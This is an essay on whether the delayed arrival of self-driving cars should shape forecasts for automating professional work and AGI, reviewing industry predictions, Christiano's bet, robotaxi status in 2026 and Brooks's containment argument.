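# Should progress in one automation domain inform forecasts for another?

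## What does it mean to forecast one kind of automation from another?

Forecasts of automation estimate when machines will be able to do some kind of work that people now do, and how soon they will take it over. Few kinds of work have gone through this whole process with modern artificial intelligence (AI), so forecasters take the timetable from a field where machines have been tested for longer and apply it to a newer one. They often use driving. Technology companies and carmakers promised driverless cars years before anyone could hail one, but driverless rides are now available. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities with driverless rides from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 1.5 million such rides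 in California in September 2026.

The leaders of AI companies now make similar promises about desk work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that his company's tools will automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI has predicted human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks within twelve to eighteen months. Newport reports both forecasts in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?* and adds that some of the same leaders have begun to back away from such predictions. Does the late arrival of self-driving cars give us reason to expect that AI lawyers and programmers will be late too?

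*Who's Gonna Drive You Home?* (Brunner, 2026) uses the history of self-driving cars to forecast the automation of office work. A few years before the Covid pandemic, when Brunner's youngest son was getting his driving licence, Brunner told him that he belonged to the last generation that would need one. The cars kept improving, but the last few percent of situations (construction zones, bad weather, people behaving oddly) delayed them far more than their frequency suggested. Brunner therefore expects office workers to be replaced more slowly and unevenly than demonstrations suggest. Others answer that driving is unusually hard for a machine, so its history has little bearing on contracts or code. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because calling automation "late" can refer to three different events.

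### Capability, deployment and job loss

The capability date is when an AI system can first do a task at the required standard. The deployment date is when such systems do a stated share of the task in ordinary use. Job loss is separate from both, and happens when employers stop paying people for the work because machines do it.

Junior lawyers do legal research, which means searching statutes and past cases. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, uses this work to show how a technology spreads. A laboratory builds a new language model, a company turns it into a research tool, and then somebody has to persuade law firms to adopt it. If the tool still misses cases that a careful junior would find, the capability date is late. If the tool is good enough but the partners worry about confidentiality or keep to their habits, only the deployment date is late. Every firm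 could also adopt the tool and keep all its juniors, because cheaper research brings in more clients. Brunner thinks something like this has happened in radiology, where AI tools are common and the need for radiologists has risen.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the "required standard" and "stated share" in these definitions are chosen. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that this is very weak evidence that AI can practise law, since the exam rewards recall of memorised material and practice demands much else. A forecaster who takes the exam as the standard will therefore record an earlier capability date than one who requires AI to do a lawyer's job. The choice of share matters too. Narayanan and Kapoor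 cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Deployment was therefore much further along as a share of people than as a share of hours.

Their own scheme has more stages: invention of a method, innovation (turning the method into a product), adoption by a person or firm, and diffusion through society. Invention and innovation come roughly before the capability date for a professional task, because a firm needs a working tool, not just a promising model. Adoption and diffusion happen between that date and deployment.

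People who know the field well seem to confuse these events even after a warning. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and gave them the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but for every *occupation* they gave the same chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a gap of nearly seventy years is hard to explain. Grace and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, but they suggest that some respondents may have read the question about occupations as one about adoption, despite its wording. The order of the questions may also have mattered, since respondents considered four occupations individually, including truck driver and surgeon, before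 giving the later date.

Job loss also depends on the forces that create new jobs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts opinion on AI and white-collar work into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to substitute for a large part of this work over roughly a decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more jobs for people than it removes. The Carnegie Endowment traces the disagreement to two questions: when AI will complete many work tasks reliably, and how strong the forces that create new jobs are. The history of driverless cars might help answer the first question, but it is much less obvious that it can help answer the second.

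### Driving levels, cognitive professions and AGI

The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering association SAE International, which grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 system does all of the driving within set limits, such as one district, one type of road or fair weather, and if something fails, it reaches a safe state without anyone in the car having to take over. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere on the roads of its region, in all conditions that a typically skilled person could reasonably manage. A car that pulls over in a white-out snowstorm can still be Level 5, because a person would have to stop too. Waymo's cars operate at Level 4.

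These grades are a poor guide to difficulty. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, as SAE International points out, so nobody can say when Level 4 arrived without specifying the conditions the system must handle. The level also reflects what the manufacturer designed the system to do, and there is no complete set of tests for confirming the level.

The other side of the comparison is the cognitive professions, meaning occupations that consist mostly of reading, reasoning, writing, calculating or deciding, and that people can largely do at a computer. Programmers and most lawyers belong to this group. In medicine, radiologists who read scans also belong to it, but surgeons do not.

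Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do whatever a human mind can do. Authors disagree about what that includes, and driving is a borderline case. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in his essay *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), takes it as certain that AGI ought to be able to drive a car. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a narrower definition: a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every "primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Driving a taxi presumably falls outside that. The median expert on its panel expected such a system in 2050, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. The forecasting company FutureSearch sets a lower bar still,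 requiring only that AI be able to do *most* purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. A delay in driving could therefore delay AGI as Brooks understands it without delaying either of the narrower kinds.

### Inside and outside views

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. After about a year he asked each member to write down, privately, how long a finished draft would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. Nobody, including the expert, had thought to use this knowledge. The team carried on, and the book took eight more years.

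Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, uses the story to separate two ways of forecasting. The inside view reasons from the details of the present case, here the chapters already written and the plan for the rest. The outside view starts from how similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. The forecaster takes a starting figure from those cases and adjusts it for whatever is special about the present one. Kahneman concedes that the near-perfect match in his own story was a fluke, and he says the method depends on choosing a proper reference class. A forecast for AI lawyers based only on driverless cars has a reference class with one member, which makes it closer to an analogy than to a base rate. Calling both "the outside view" can obscure this difference. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI, complained in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that people had stretched the term to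 cover many other kinds of reasoning, and recommended that they stop using it.

### Four inferences from late cars

People who argue from late cars to late office AI may have any of four inferences in mind, and they often run several together.

The containment argument comes closest to a proof. Brooks calls a self-driving car "a lower bound on human level intelligence", and in a reply to a reader he argues that AGI is a strict superset of driving, so it must take at least as long. AGI cannot arrive before AI can do every task that AGI requires. If driving is one of those tasks, then T(AGI) ≥ T(driving), where T(x) is the date when AI can first do x. This argument needs a definition of AGI that includes driving, and a grade of driving that machines have not yet reached, since a bound in the past constrains nothing. It also needs a date for when AI will be able to drive, rather than for when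 driverless cars will be widely deployed. Brooks took his figure of 30 to 50 years from Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, and one of his readers objected that Urmson was describing how long driverless cars would take to phase in after the first small deployments. Brooks answered that Urmson meant Level 5. Even if the argument is sound, it gives a lower bound only for AGI, and not for a system that can draft contracts and do nothing else.

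The inference from forecaster bias concerns people more than machines. Fortune (2024) reports that Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, expects predictions of mass job loss from AI to prove as unrealistic as the promises of robotaxis, including Elon Musk's forecast of a million Teslas on the road as taxis by 2020. A plausible cause of such errors is the inside view, the habit of basing predictions on plans and scenarios, to which Kahneman and Dan Lovallo trace over-optimistic forecasts in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). A software founder can fall into that habit as easily as a carmaker. For the inference to hold, the dates promised for automation must have been too early in many fields, and the people now forecasting the automation of desk work must share the habits or incentives of those who were wrong. The record must also include sober forecasts that have been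 forgotten, or we can conclude only that famous promises tend to be rash. Warner's comparison also mixes two kinds of forecast, since Musk promised cars in service, while one of the forecasts Warner doubts, a Goldman Sachs estimate of 300 million full-time jobs at risk, is about employment.

Some people point instead to an obstacle that slowed the cars and will also slow the office systems, usually the difficulty of being reliable in rare situations. strangecosmos, in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, quotes an October 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI research behind Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022. Around 2014, Karpathy had a faultless demonstration ride in one of the cars that became Waymo's, and thought the product was very close. He now describes the work in between as a "march of nines", in which getting from 99% reliability to 99.9% takes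 as much effort as getting from 90% to 99%. He thinks production software shares the problem, because one mistake can leak the personal records of millions, but that many other jobs may not. The inference therefore holds only if rare situations really account for the wait in driving, and if rare errors in the profession in question are comparably harmful and hard to catch beforehand. Brunner finds his own analogy imperfect here, since an office can keep a person to review the output and still get much of the benefit.

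Reliability is not the only possible reason self-driving cars took so long to develop. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor stress how slowly the cars could gather experience. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but safety limited how far each round could expand on the last, and the process took more than two decades. A profession would face the same obstacle if its AI systems had to learn from real clients or patients.

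Slow adoption in one domain can be a reason to expect slow adoption in another, even if the technology works. *Dude, where is my self-driving train?* describes how even trains, which run on rails, are automated far less than is technically and economically possible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI in general to be adopted slowly too, because organisations have to change their workflows, much of their knowledge is unwritten, and the law restricts risky uses. The inference from trains to a profession holds only if the causes of delay lie outside the technology and are also present in that profession. An accountancy firm has no train drivers' union and no rolling stock to replace, but it does have regulators, clients and old habits. These delays are a reason to forecast later deployment, and therefore later effects on jobs, but not to forecast that AI will become capable of the work later.

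Because the four inferences rest on different facts, any of them can hold while another fails. AI might draft routine contracts well by next year, with no significant shared obstacle, yet take another fifteen years to be adopted by law firms. Or the builders of office AI might make realistic forecasts, so that correcting for optimism would be a mistake, even though rare errors still kept their systems out of hospitals. The inferences also overlap. Carmakers were too optimistic partly because they underestimated the problem of rare situations. A forecaster who adds years for optimism, for reliability, and for slow adoption may therefore count the same delay three times.

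### The inference in the other direction

Brunner acknowledges that many people consider office AI fundamentally different from driverless cars. They argue that some tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, an observation known as Moravec's paradox, and that seeing and moving through a busy street may be among the hardest. A driver must also act within a second or so, cannot undo the action, and may kill someone by getting it wrong. Programmers, by contrast, can run tests before releasing anything, and lawyers can reread a draft the next morning or give it to a colleague. If these features explain why driverless cars were late, the delay is specific to driving, and AI could be doing most of the work of a law office while cars still struggle with snow.

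This argument also depends on two conditions. The features that made driving hard must be largely absent from the profession, which is more plausible for a first draft than for a court filing due within the hour. Those features must also account for most of the delay in driving, since any delay caused by regulators or salesmanship could recur in office work. The argument is about capability, so someone who fully accepts it can still expect law firms to adopt the technology slowly, and can still discount a chief executive's promise of eighteen months.

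## What was forecast for self-driving cars, and what happened?

In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns told a robotics conference in Santa Cruz that his vehicle had driven itself at 90 kilometres an hour on the autobahn outside Munich. Brooks, who attended the conference, later called the demonstration monumental. Almost forty years later, in November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Brooks attributes the long wait to rare cases, which he says hold up deployment even when a system performs well in the average case.

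The next public tests came from DARPA, the American military's research agency, which offered prizes for vehicles that could finish a course with nobody aboard. In March 2004 fifteen vehicles set out on a desert route of about 140 miles, and the best covered a little over seven. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. Two years later six teams finished a 60-mile course through a mock town, among other moving cars. The improvement across those three races gave some reason to expect driverless cars within a few years. Chris Urmson, who led the technical work on Carnegie Mellon University's winning entry in the third race, then joined Google's self-driving project, which began in 2009 and later became Waymo.

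### What the companies promised

Elon Musk made the best-known promises, and Brooks lists several of them. In 2015 Musk predicted "complete autonomy" for Teslas by 2017 and regulatory approval a year later. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 that people would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. In 2019 he promised a million robotaxis by 2020. Each date was at most about three years away when he gave it.

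In response to the 2019 promise, Brooks forecast that on the last day of 2020, no Tesla would be carrying paying members of the public on ordinary streets, to destinations they chose, without a safety driver. He was right. Tesla didn't begin its taxi service in Austin until June 2025, when it had ten to twelve cars with an employee in each to monitor it, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

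*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that industry leaders had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the start of 2026. By Brooks's count, none of the twenty had come true, though the leaders had retracted some of them.

Urmson's forecasts are harder to score because he made several. He once hoped driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a licence, but they were not. His 2019 figure of 30 to 50 years still has decades to run. In interviews that year, which a reader of Brooks quoted, he also expected small deployments and tens of thousands of vehicles on the road within five years. The small deployments arrived on time, but the number of vehicles did not reach the tens of thousands.

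Waymo's purchasing plans give another measure of what the industry expected. In May 2018 it announced an agreement with Fiat Chrysler for up to 62,000 minivans, but it later built its fleet mostly from Jaguars. More than eight years after the announcement, the whole fleet seems to have numbered 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives that figure for two recalls that apparently covered every car. It is about 7% of the number of minivans Waymo could have bought under the agreement. Waymo was free to order fewer, so the agreement shows what the company wanted to be ready for and is weaker evidence than a forecast.

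Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco, and it then expanded to other cities. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her for some distance. Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely forthcoming about this and other safety problems. California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors halted operations that autumn and closed the service for good in December 2024.

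### Brooks's own predictions

Brooks published a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Most of his predictions about driving take the form "no earlier than" a given date. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens before that date, so a run of successes shows that Brooks was right to expect delay, but not that he knew how long it would be.

Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not be operating in ten major American cities before 2025, or in fifty of the hundred largest before 2028. The first prediction has held. At the start of 2026, he counted five cities for Waymo and thought it unlikely that the company would reach fifty before 2028. He also predicted that there would be no dedicated freeway lane for driverless cars before 2021, and no lane where they would drive close together at high speed before 2024. Neither kind of lane exists.

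One prediction was arguably too pessimistic. Brooks had said that no driverless taxi in a major city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked before 2032. By the beginning of 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He did not count his prediction as wrong, because people help the cars remotely and the cars stop in fewer places than a human driver would. He added a category to his scorecard for such cases, called "hemming and hawing". His point about stopping places is fair, since Waymo rarely drops him at his own door, but a passenger in 2018 who was shown today's service would probably have said that the prediction had failed.

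His view of Tesla became outdated sooner. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was not on a path to a real service, and that its planned taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. That car, the Cybercab, was carrying paying passengers in Austin and Dallas by December, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Sceptics of self-driving cars have a much better forecasting record than enthusiasts, but their forecasts can also prove wrong within a year.

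### Christiano's bet

Executives sell cars and raise money, so their predictions may be a poor guide to what informed people believed. Better evidence comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who made a bet about self-driving cars and published an account of how he lost (Christiano 2023).

Early in 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He later made about a dozen similar bets, because everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. He had spent ten to twenty hours learning about the field, but he relied mainly on the general argument that seven years is a long time and people are too confident when they extrapolate from what a technology cannot do yet. He lowered his estimate to 50–60% by mid-2017 and to below 50% by 2018.

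In July 2023, Christiano thought that only Phoenix clearly qualified, and only since 2022. San Francisco was close, but the companies there still had waiting lists, and one reader who used Cruise could ride only between 10pm and 5am in half the city. Christiano paid the bet. After reviewing the evidence he had in 2016, he decided that he should have given a 30–40% chance that ten cities would qualify. He also thought that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the date depended on many things that could have gone differently, including a pandemic that set back all ride-hailing.

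Christiano says that not everyone was too optimistic. Almost everybody he asked in technology and academia thought 50% was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He finds three signs of wild optimism: company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk. He discounts the valuations because an investor can sensibly back a project that will probably fail if success would pay enough. Brooks remembers the period differently, writing that people took his 2018 predictions as extremely pessimistic and that driving has turned out to be much harder than everyone believed.

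Both men are describing the people around them, and neither took a survey. Christiano's acquaintances staked money at the time, so their scepticism is less likely to be exaggerated in hindsight. But taking the other side of an even bet shows only that a person thinks the chance is below half, and people who agreed with Christiano had no reason to bet against him. Urmson was as much of an insider as anyone, and he had hoped for 2020. Still, the bets are enough to rule out the idea that the whole field expected driverless cars by 2020 and was surprised. At least some of the people doing the work quietly doubted the public promises made by people with something to sell. Asking the engineers would have left an observer much less wrong than reading the announcements.

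Christiano made another forecast in July 2023, when he was asked in the discussion under his post how long ten cities would now take. His median was two and a half years, or about January 2026, for ten of the fifty largest cities to have self-driving cars that any member of the public could hail. Waymo was in five cities on that date, and Compton counted fourteen at the start of September. If every city with cars in service counts, the tenth came at most eight months after his median. He had warned that he knew nothing beyond the public announcements, and had changed the figure within a minute of posting it.

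### Where the services stand in late 2026

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Most of these rides are probably in California, based on Hubbard's September figures.

The cars appear to be considerably safer than human drivers. Waymo calculates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so miles driven two years ago may reveal little about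 the cars on the road now. He also thinks the public will want robotaxis to be far safer than people before accepting them everywhere.

Waymo has had the most trouble on freeways. It began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. In the spring of 2026, some of its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the first time and recalled thousands of vehicles, as described in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. Its cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. One car drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles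 called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in every city.

*Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported two recalls within days of the ban, one concerning these closed lanes and the other a failure to stay stopped when a police officer signals by hand. Waymo had corrected the hand-signal fault with a software update before filing the recall. It has no lasting repair yet for the closed lanes, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. Sataua adds that the company says nobody was hurt in the recent incidents. The cars crash far less often than human drivers, but they cannot be relied on to notice that a road is closed.

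Tesla is smaller but growing quickly. It began carrying passengers in Austin without a safety monitor early in 2026, and its service area there reached 689 square miles in December, though enthusiasts have found parts of it where they cannot get a car. In October Musk claimed a win over Waymo based on one week in Austin, when Teslas covered 438,000 driverless miles against a Waymo average of 406,000. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that the Waymo average was from the spring, and that Waymo was driving 3.9 million miles a week nationwide to Tesla's 558,000. By early December Tesla's fleet was covering about 230,000 miles a day, nearly three times its pace six weeks before. Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles in the fleet, most of them in Texas and Florida. He also notes that the ten million miles Tesla celebrated that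 week may include some with a supervisor aboard.

Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest operator in China, where its rivals include WeRide and Pony.ai (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*). Apollo Go had a presence in thirty cities by October and covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). That count of cities includes places such as London, where it is still testing, so it is not comparable with Waymo's fourteen. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and runs driverless services in China's biggest cities. Its revenue from passenger fares had grown almost fivefold in a year, but it was still making an operating loss (杨, 2026, *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*).

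### Remote assistance

Waymo's cars operate with no one in the driver's seat, but they can receive remote assistance. When a car meets a situation it cannot resolve, a person in an operations centre views its camera images and tells it what to do, for example by confirming that a junction is clear or choosing a spot for it to move to. The car still does its own steering and braking. The SAE taxonomy of driving levels does not treat such advice as driving, so a Level 4 car may use it. Brooks takes a stricter view and says that the promise of Level 4 was a car that would not need remote assistance.

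A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much can depend on the staff who answer the cars' requests for help. Drivers there must treat a junction with dark traffic lights as if it had a stop sign at every entrance. Waymo had designed its cars to do so, but in some cases they also had to request confirmation from a person, a precaution dating from when the fleet was small. Waymo said, in a statement quoted by Brooks, that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The requests came in faster than the staff could deal with them. Cars sat waiting at junctions, other cars queued behind them, and Waymo eventually suspended the service and sent the fleet back to its depots in waves. It then began changing the software so that cars would recognise a power cut and proceed with less hesitation.

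A few people can usually look after many self-driving cars because the cars run into trouble at different times. In a power cut, the cars all run into the same trouble at once, so a company that wants to be prepared must either employ more people than it usually needs or make the cars able to handle such problems without human help.

Remote assistance also affects the cost of the service, since the point of a driverless taxi was to avoid paying someone for every car. The companies do not publish how often the cars need remote help. Brooks says people believe it happens every few miles, and he expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the business makes money. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for physical jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

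### Where the time went

Technology caused most of the early delay. In May 2019, Brooks wrote that every trial on public roads anywhere in the world still had a safety person in the vehicle. If the technology was not ready, friendlier laws or cheaper cars could not have made the promises for 2017 and 2018 come true. Karpathy's account of the slow progress from good to reliable applies to these years. The trouble with closed freeway lanes suggests that some of the technical work is still unfinished, since the same fault returned a few months after Waymo thought it was fixed.

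Regulation seems to have delayed self-driving cars less than people often suppose. Arizona welcomed test cars from 2015 but had no driverless service open to the public until the 2020s. California's state commission postponed a vote in the summer of 2023 on letting Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but approved it that August. Rules do affect where the cars appear. Kothari links Tesla's concentration in Texas and Florida to those states' lighter restrictions. It is hard to say whether something like the November freeway ban counts as a regulatory or a technical setback, since a regulator imposed it, but only because cars kept driving into places where people were working.

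By July 2023 Christiano judged the technology and regulation mature enough for companies to deploy, so the slow spread after that needs other explanations as well, one of which is money. Waymo raised $5.6 billion for its expansion to new cities in 2025, when its revenue was running at about $350 million a year, and nearly half the miles it now drives in California are without a passenger, according to Hubbard. All three companies that had put driverless taxis into service in the United States by the end of 2025 belonged wholly or partly to a very large corporation, and smaller firms could hardly have paid for such a long wait.

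The collapse of Cruise is the clearest case of a company's own failure. In mid-2023 a reader of Christiano's post listed San Francisco, Austin, Phoenix, Houston and Dallas among the cities where Cruise was already operating in some form, with Miami and Nashville announced. Waymo did not open in Dallas until February 2026. If Cruise had survived and kept to its plans, the tenth city might have come a year or two sooner. But Cruise admitted that people were intervening in its cars' driving a few per cent of the time, and it is quite possible that a more careful Cruise would have expanded more slowly. There is not enough evidence to estimate how many years of delay each cause added.

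### How late were the cars?

The answer depends on which event one was waiting for, as the following comparison shows.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small driverless services | Urmson in 2019: within five years | Phoenix suburbs, 2020 | On time |
| Taxi with free choice of stops in one major city | Prediction of 2018: no earlier than 2032 | San Francisco, 2024, with remote assistance | About eight years early |
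| Ride-hailing in ten American cities | Bet of 2016: even odds by July 2023 | Between January and September 2026 | About three years late |
| A Tesla whose owner can sleep on the way | Musk in 2017: about 2019 | Owners must still supervise | Seven years late so far |
| A million driverless Teslas | Musk in 2019: 2020 | About 1,300 taxis | Six years late so far |

The date in a single row can shift by months depending on how the milestone is defined. Waymo opened in Dallas in February 2026, but only to people on a list. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) for 4 August announces that the service is open to anyone in the city, and *From the road* (2026) for 14 October announces the same for San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. If "available" means available to anyone with a phone, the ten-city milestone may therefore have slipped into the autumn. Some of the bets that Christiano discusses had the harder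 condition that the cars be able to cover more than half of the commutes in each city, and his 2023 median for that version was a year later.

The 2016 bet is perhaps the fairest measure, because it had a date, a probability and a definition that two people had agreed on. Christiano gave the industry about seven and a half years, and it took a little over ten. The longest delays in the table are for the car that a family could own and sleep in, which is what many people had in mind when they first heard "self-driving". No company claimed at the start of 2026 to have reached Level 5, so that delay is still growing.

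## Must AI be able to drive before it can do professional work?

Brooks based his containment argument on Urmson's estimate that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years. Urmson had worked on them for more than ten years and ran a company that depended on them. Since even he thought they were decades away, Brooks saw no reason to expect AGI sooner. Brooks meant the title of his essay, *AGI Has Been Delayed*, ironically, because only people's expectations of when AGI would arrive had changed.

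Brooks had in mind forecasts such as that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI by 2029, and a survey at a 2018 conference, where 37% of respondents expected it within five to ten years. Urmson's range, counted from 2019, runs from 2049 to 2069. If AGI has to wait that long, both forecasts are wrong. But Brooks also complained that the experts in a recent book by Martin Ford were on average "wildly optimistic". Their average date for AGI was 2099, and a lower bound of 2069 cannot show that this is too early. Brooks's complaint relied on a separate belief, which he did not defend in the essay, that driving is a "very low bound" on general intelligence. His own date in Ford's book was 2200.

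### What the inequality covers

Write G for the set of abilities that a system must have, D for driving and, as before, T for the date when AI can first do something. If G includes D, then

T(G) ≥ T(D)

The same holds for every other ability in the set, so T(G) is at least as late as the date of the hardest one.

The chance that AI can do everything in G by some year cannot be higher than the chance that it can drive by then. Someone who gives a 50% chance of fully general AI by 2035 must give at least a 50% chance of Level 5 cars by 2035. People do break rules of this kind, as the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed did in their forecasts for tasks and occupations.

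One reader of Brooks doubted that AGI would be able to drive at all, since driving seemed to him closer to a reflex than to reasoning. The reply was that an AI is not as general as a person if it cannot do what people can be taught to do. That is fair, but it makes the argument true by definition, and only for AI that fits the definition. An accountant's abilities form a different set, P, which does not include driving, so the inequality does not imply that T(P) comes before or after T(D). An AI accountant becomes possible once AI can do the hardest part of accountancy, which might be judging whether a client's story about a missing invoice is true.

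Someone could try to reconnect the two sets through a shared ability. Another of Brooks's readers described a teenager on his first solo drive who sees a football roll into the road from a front lawn. He brakes, because a child may run after it. In winter he sees a snowball roll out from the same lawn, where children are building snowmen, and he drives on. He responds differently because he understands what children want, and a teacher or a family lawyer needs to understand that too. AI can't do either kind of work without this understanding, but the late arrival of driving doesn't show that the understanding also came late, because something else may have delayed driving. A language model can now explain the snowball in writing, whereas a car has to recognise it through a camera and react within a second or two.

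Some definitions of AGI fall between Brooks's and the purely cognitive ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, consider AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This clearly includes physical work, though "nearly all" leaves some room for exceptions. Vehicles that drove more safely than people and took over every driving job would not meet the definition on their own. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, and arrive at 0.4% by 2043. They give 60% to one of these steps, the invention and mass production of cheap, capable robots.

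The robot step matters little to their result. Removing it and keeping the other nine raises the estimate only from 0.4% to about 0.7%. They give their lowest probability, 16%, to running an AI for less than $25 an hour per human equivalent. Their pessimism therefore comes much more from the price of computing and the number of steps than from the need for robots.

### Which date for driving?

Even for AI that must do everything, the bound is only as reliable as the forecast for driving. Urmson's range for driverless cars seems to have been a forecast of deployment, as one of Brooks's readers objected. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* summarises a Slate interview in which Urmson gave the range as the time "until they're everywhere".

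A deployment date cannot be used in the inequality, because an AI could match people at everything while millions of them still drove the cars they already owned. It would be relevant to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, because they require AGI to be in use on a large scale by 2043. If driving is one of the tasks that AGI must have taken over, Urmson's range puts their AGI after that deadline.

The bound depends even more on which driving level is chosen. The forecasting site Metaculus lists October 2020 as the date Level 4 became commercially available and forecasts August 2029 for Level 5. If G requires only Level 4, the bound passed years ago. If it requires Level 5 and the forecast is right, AGI cannot come before August 2029, and Kurzweil's date is still just possible. If Brooks is right that Urmson's range was for reaching Level 5, AGI cannot come before about 2049.

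People also disagree about when Level 4 arrived. Allyn-Feuer counts his 2016 prediction that Level 4 cars would not be commercial, or close to it, by 2021 among his successes. But according to the date on Metaculus, they were on the market before 2021.

Brooks thought Urmson was too optimistic about Level 5. He expected driverless cars within Urmson's time frame only in places that had modified their roads for them. Such cars would be weaker evidence about AGI, because a car guided by road beacons doesn't have to do all the work a human driver does.

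### Driving as an early sign

A weaker version of the argument doesn't require strict containment. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, Bouchard (2023) starts from the intuition that driving is a narrow skill that needs far less sophistication than AGI. Driving should therefore come fairly early on the way from AI that wins video games to AI that can do nearly everything. If AGI were going to arrive by 2030 or 2035, we would expect somebody to have reached Level 5 by 2023, but nobody had.

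The absence of Level 5 cars counts against early AGI only to the extent that it would be less likely if AGI were close than if AGI were far away. Bouchard lists six reasons why the intuition might be wrong, and considers it "highly plausible" that driving is itself close to an AGI-level problem.

*Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* argues that it may be. On an open road, a car may meet sinkholes, landslides, and people who box it in, stand in front of it to delay it, or dress as road workers to steal its cargo. Handling all of this seems to require a general understanding of people and the world. Readers replied that human drivers don't handle such situations especially well either, and that a car needs only the kind of decision a person makes in a few seconds. The definition of Level 5 supports them, since it covers only conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably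 manage. Brooks wasn't sure whether Level 5 needs full AGI. If it does, then T(D) ≥ T(G) as well as T(G) ≥ T(D), so the two dates are the same. Driving would then be useless as an early sign of AGI, because the absence of self-driving would show only that AGI had not arrived yet.

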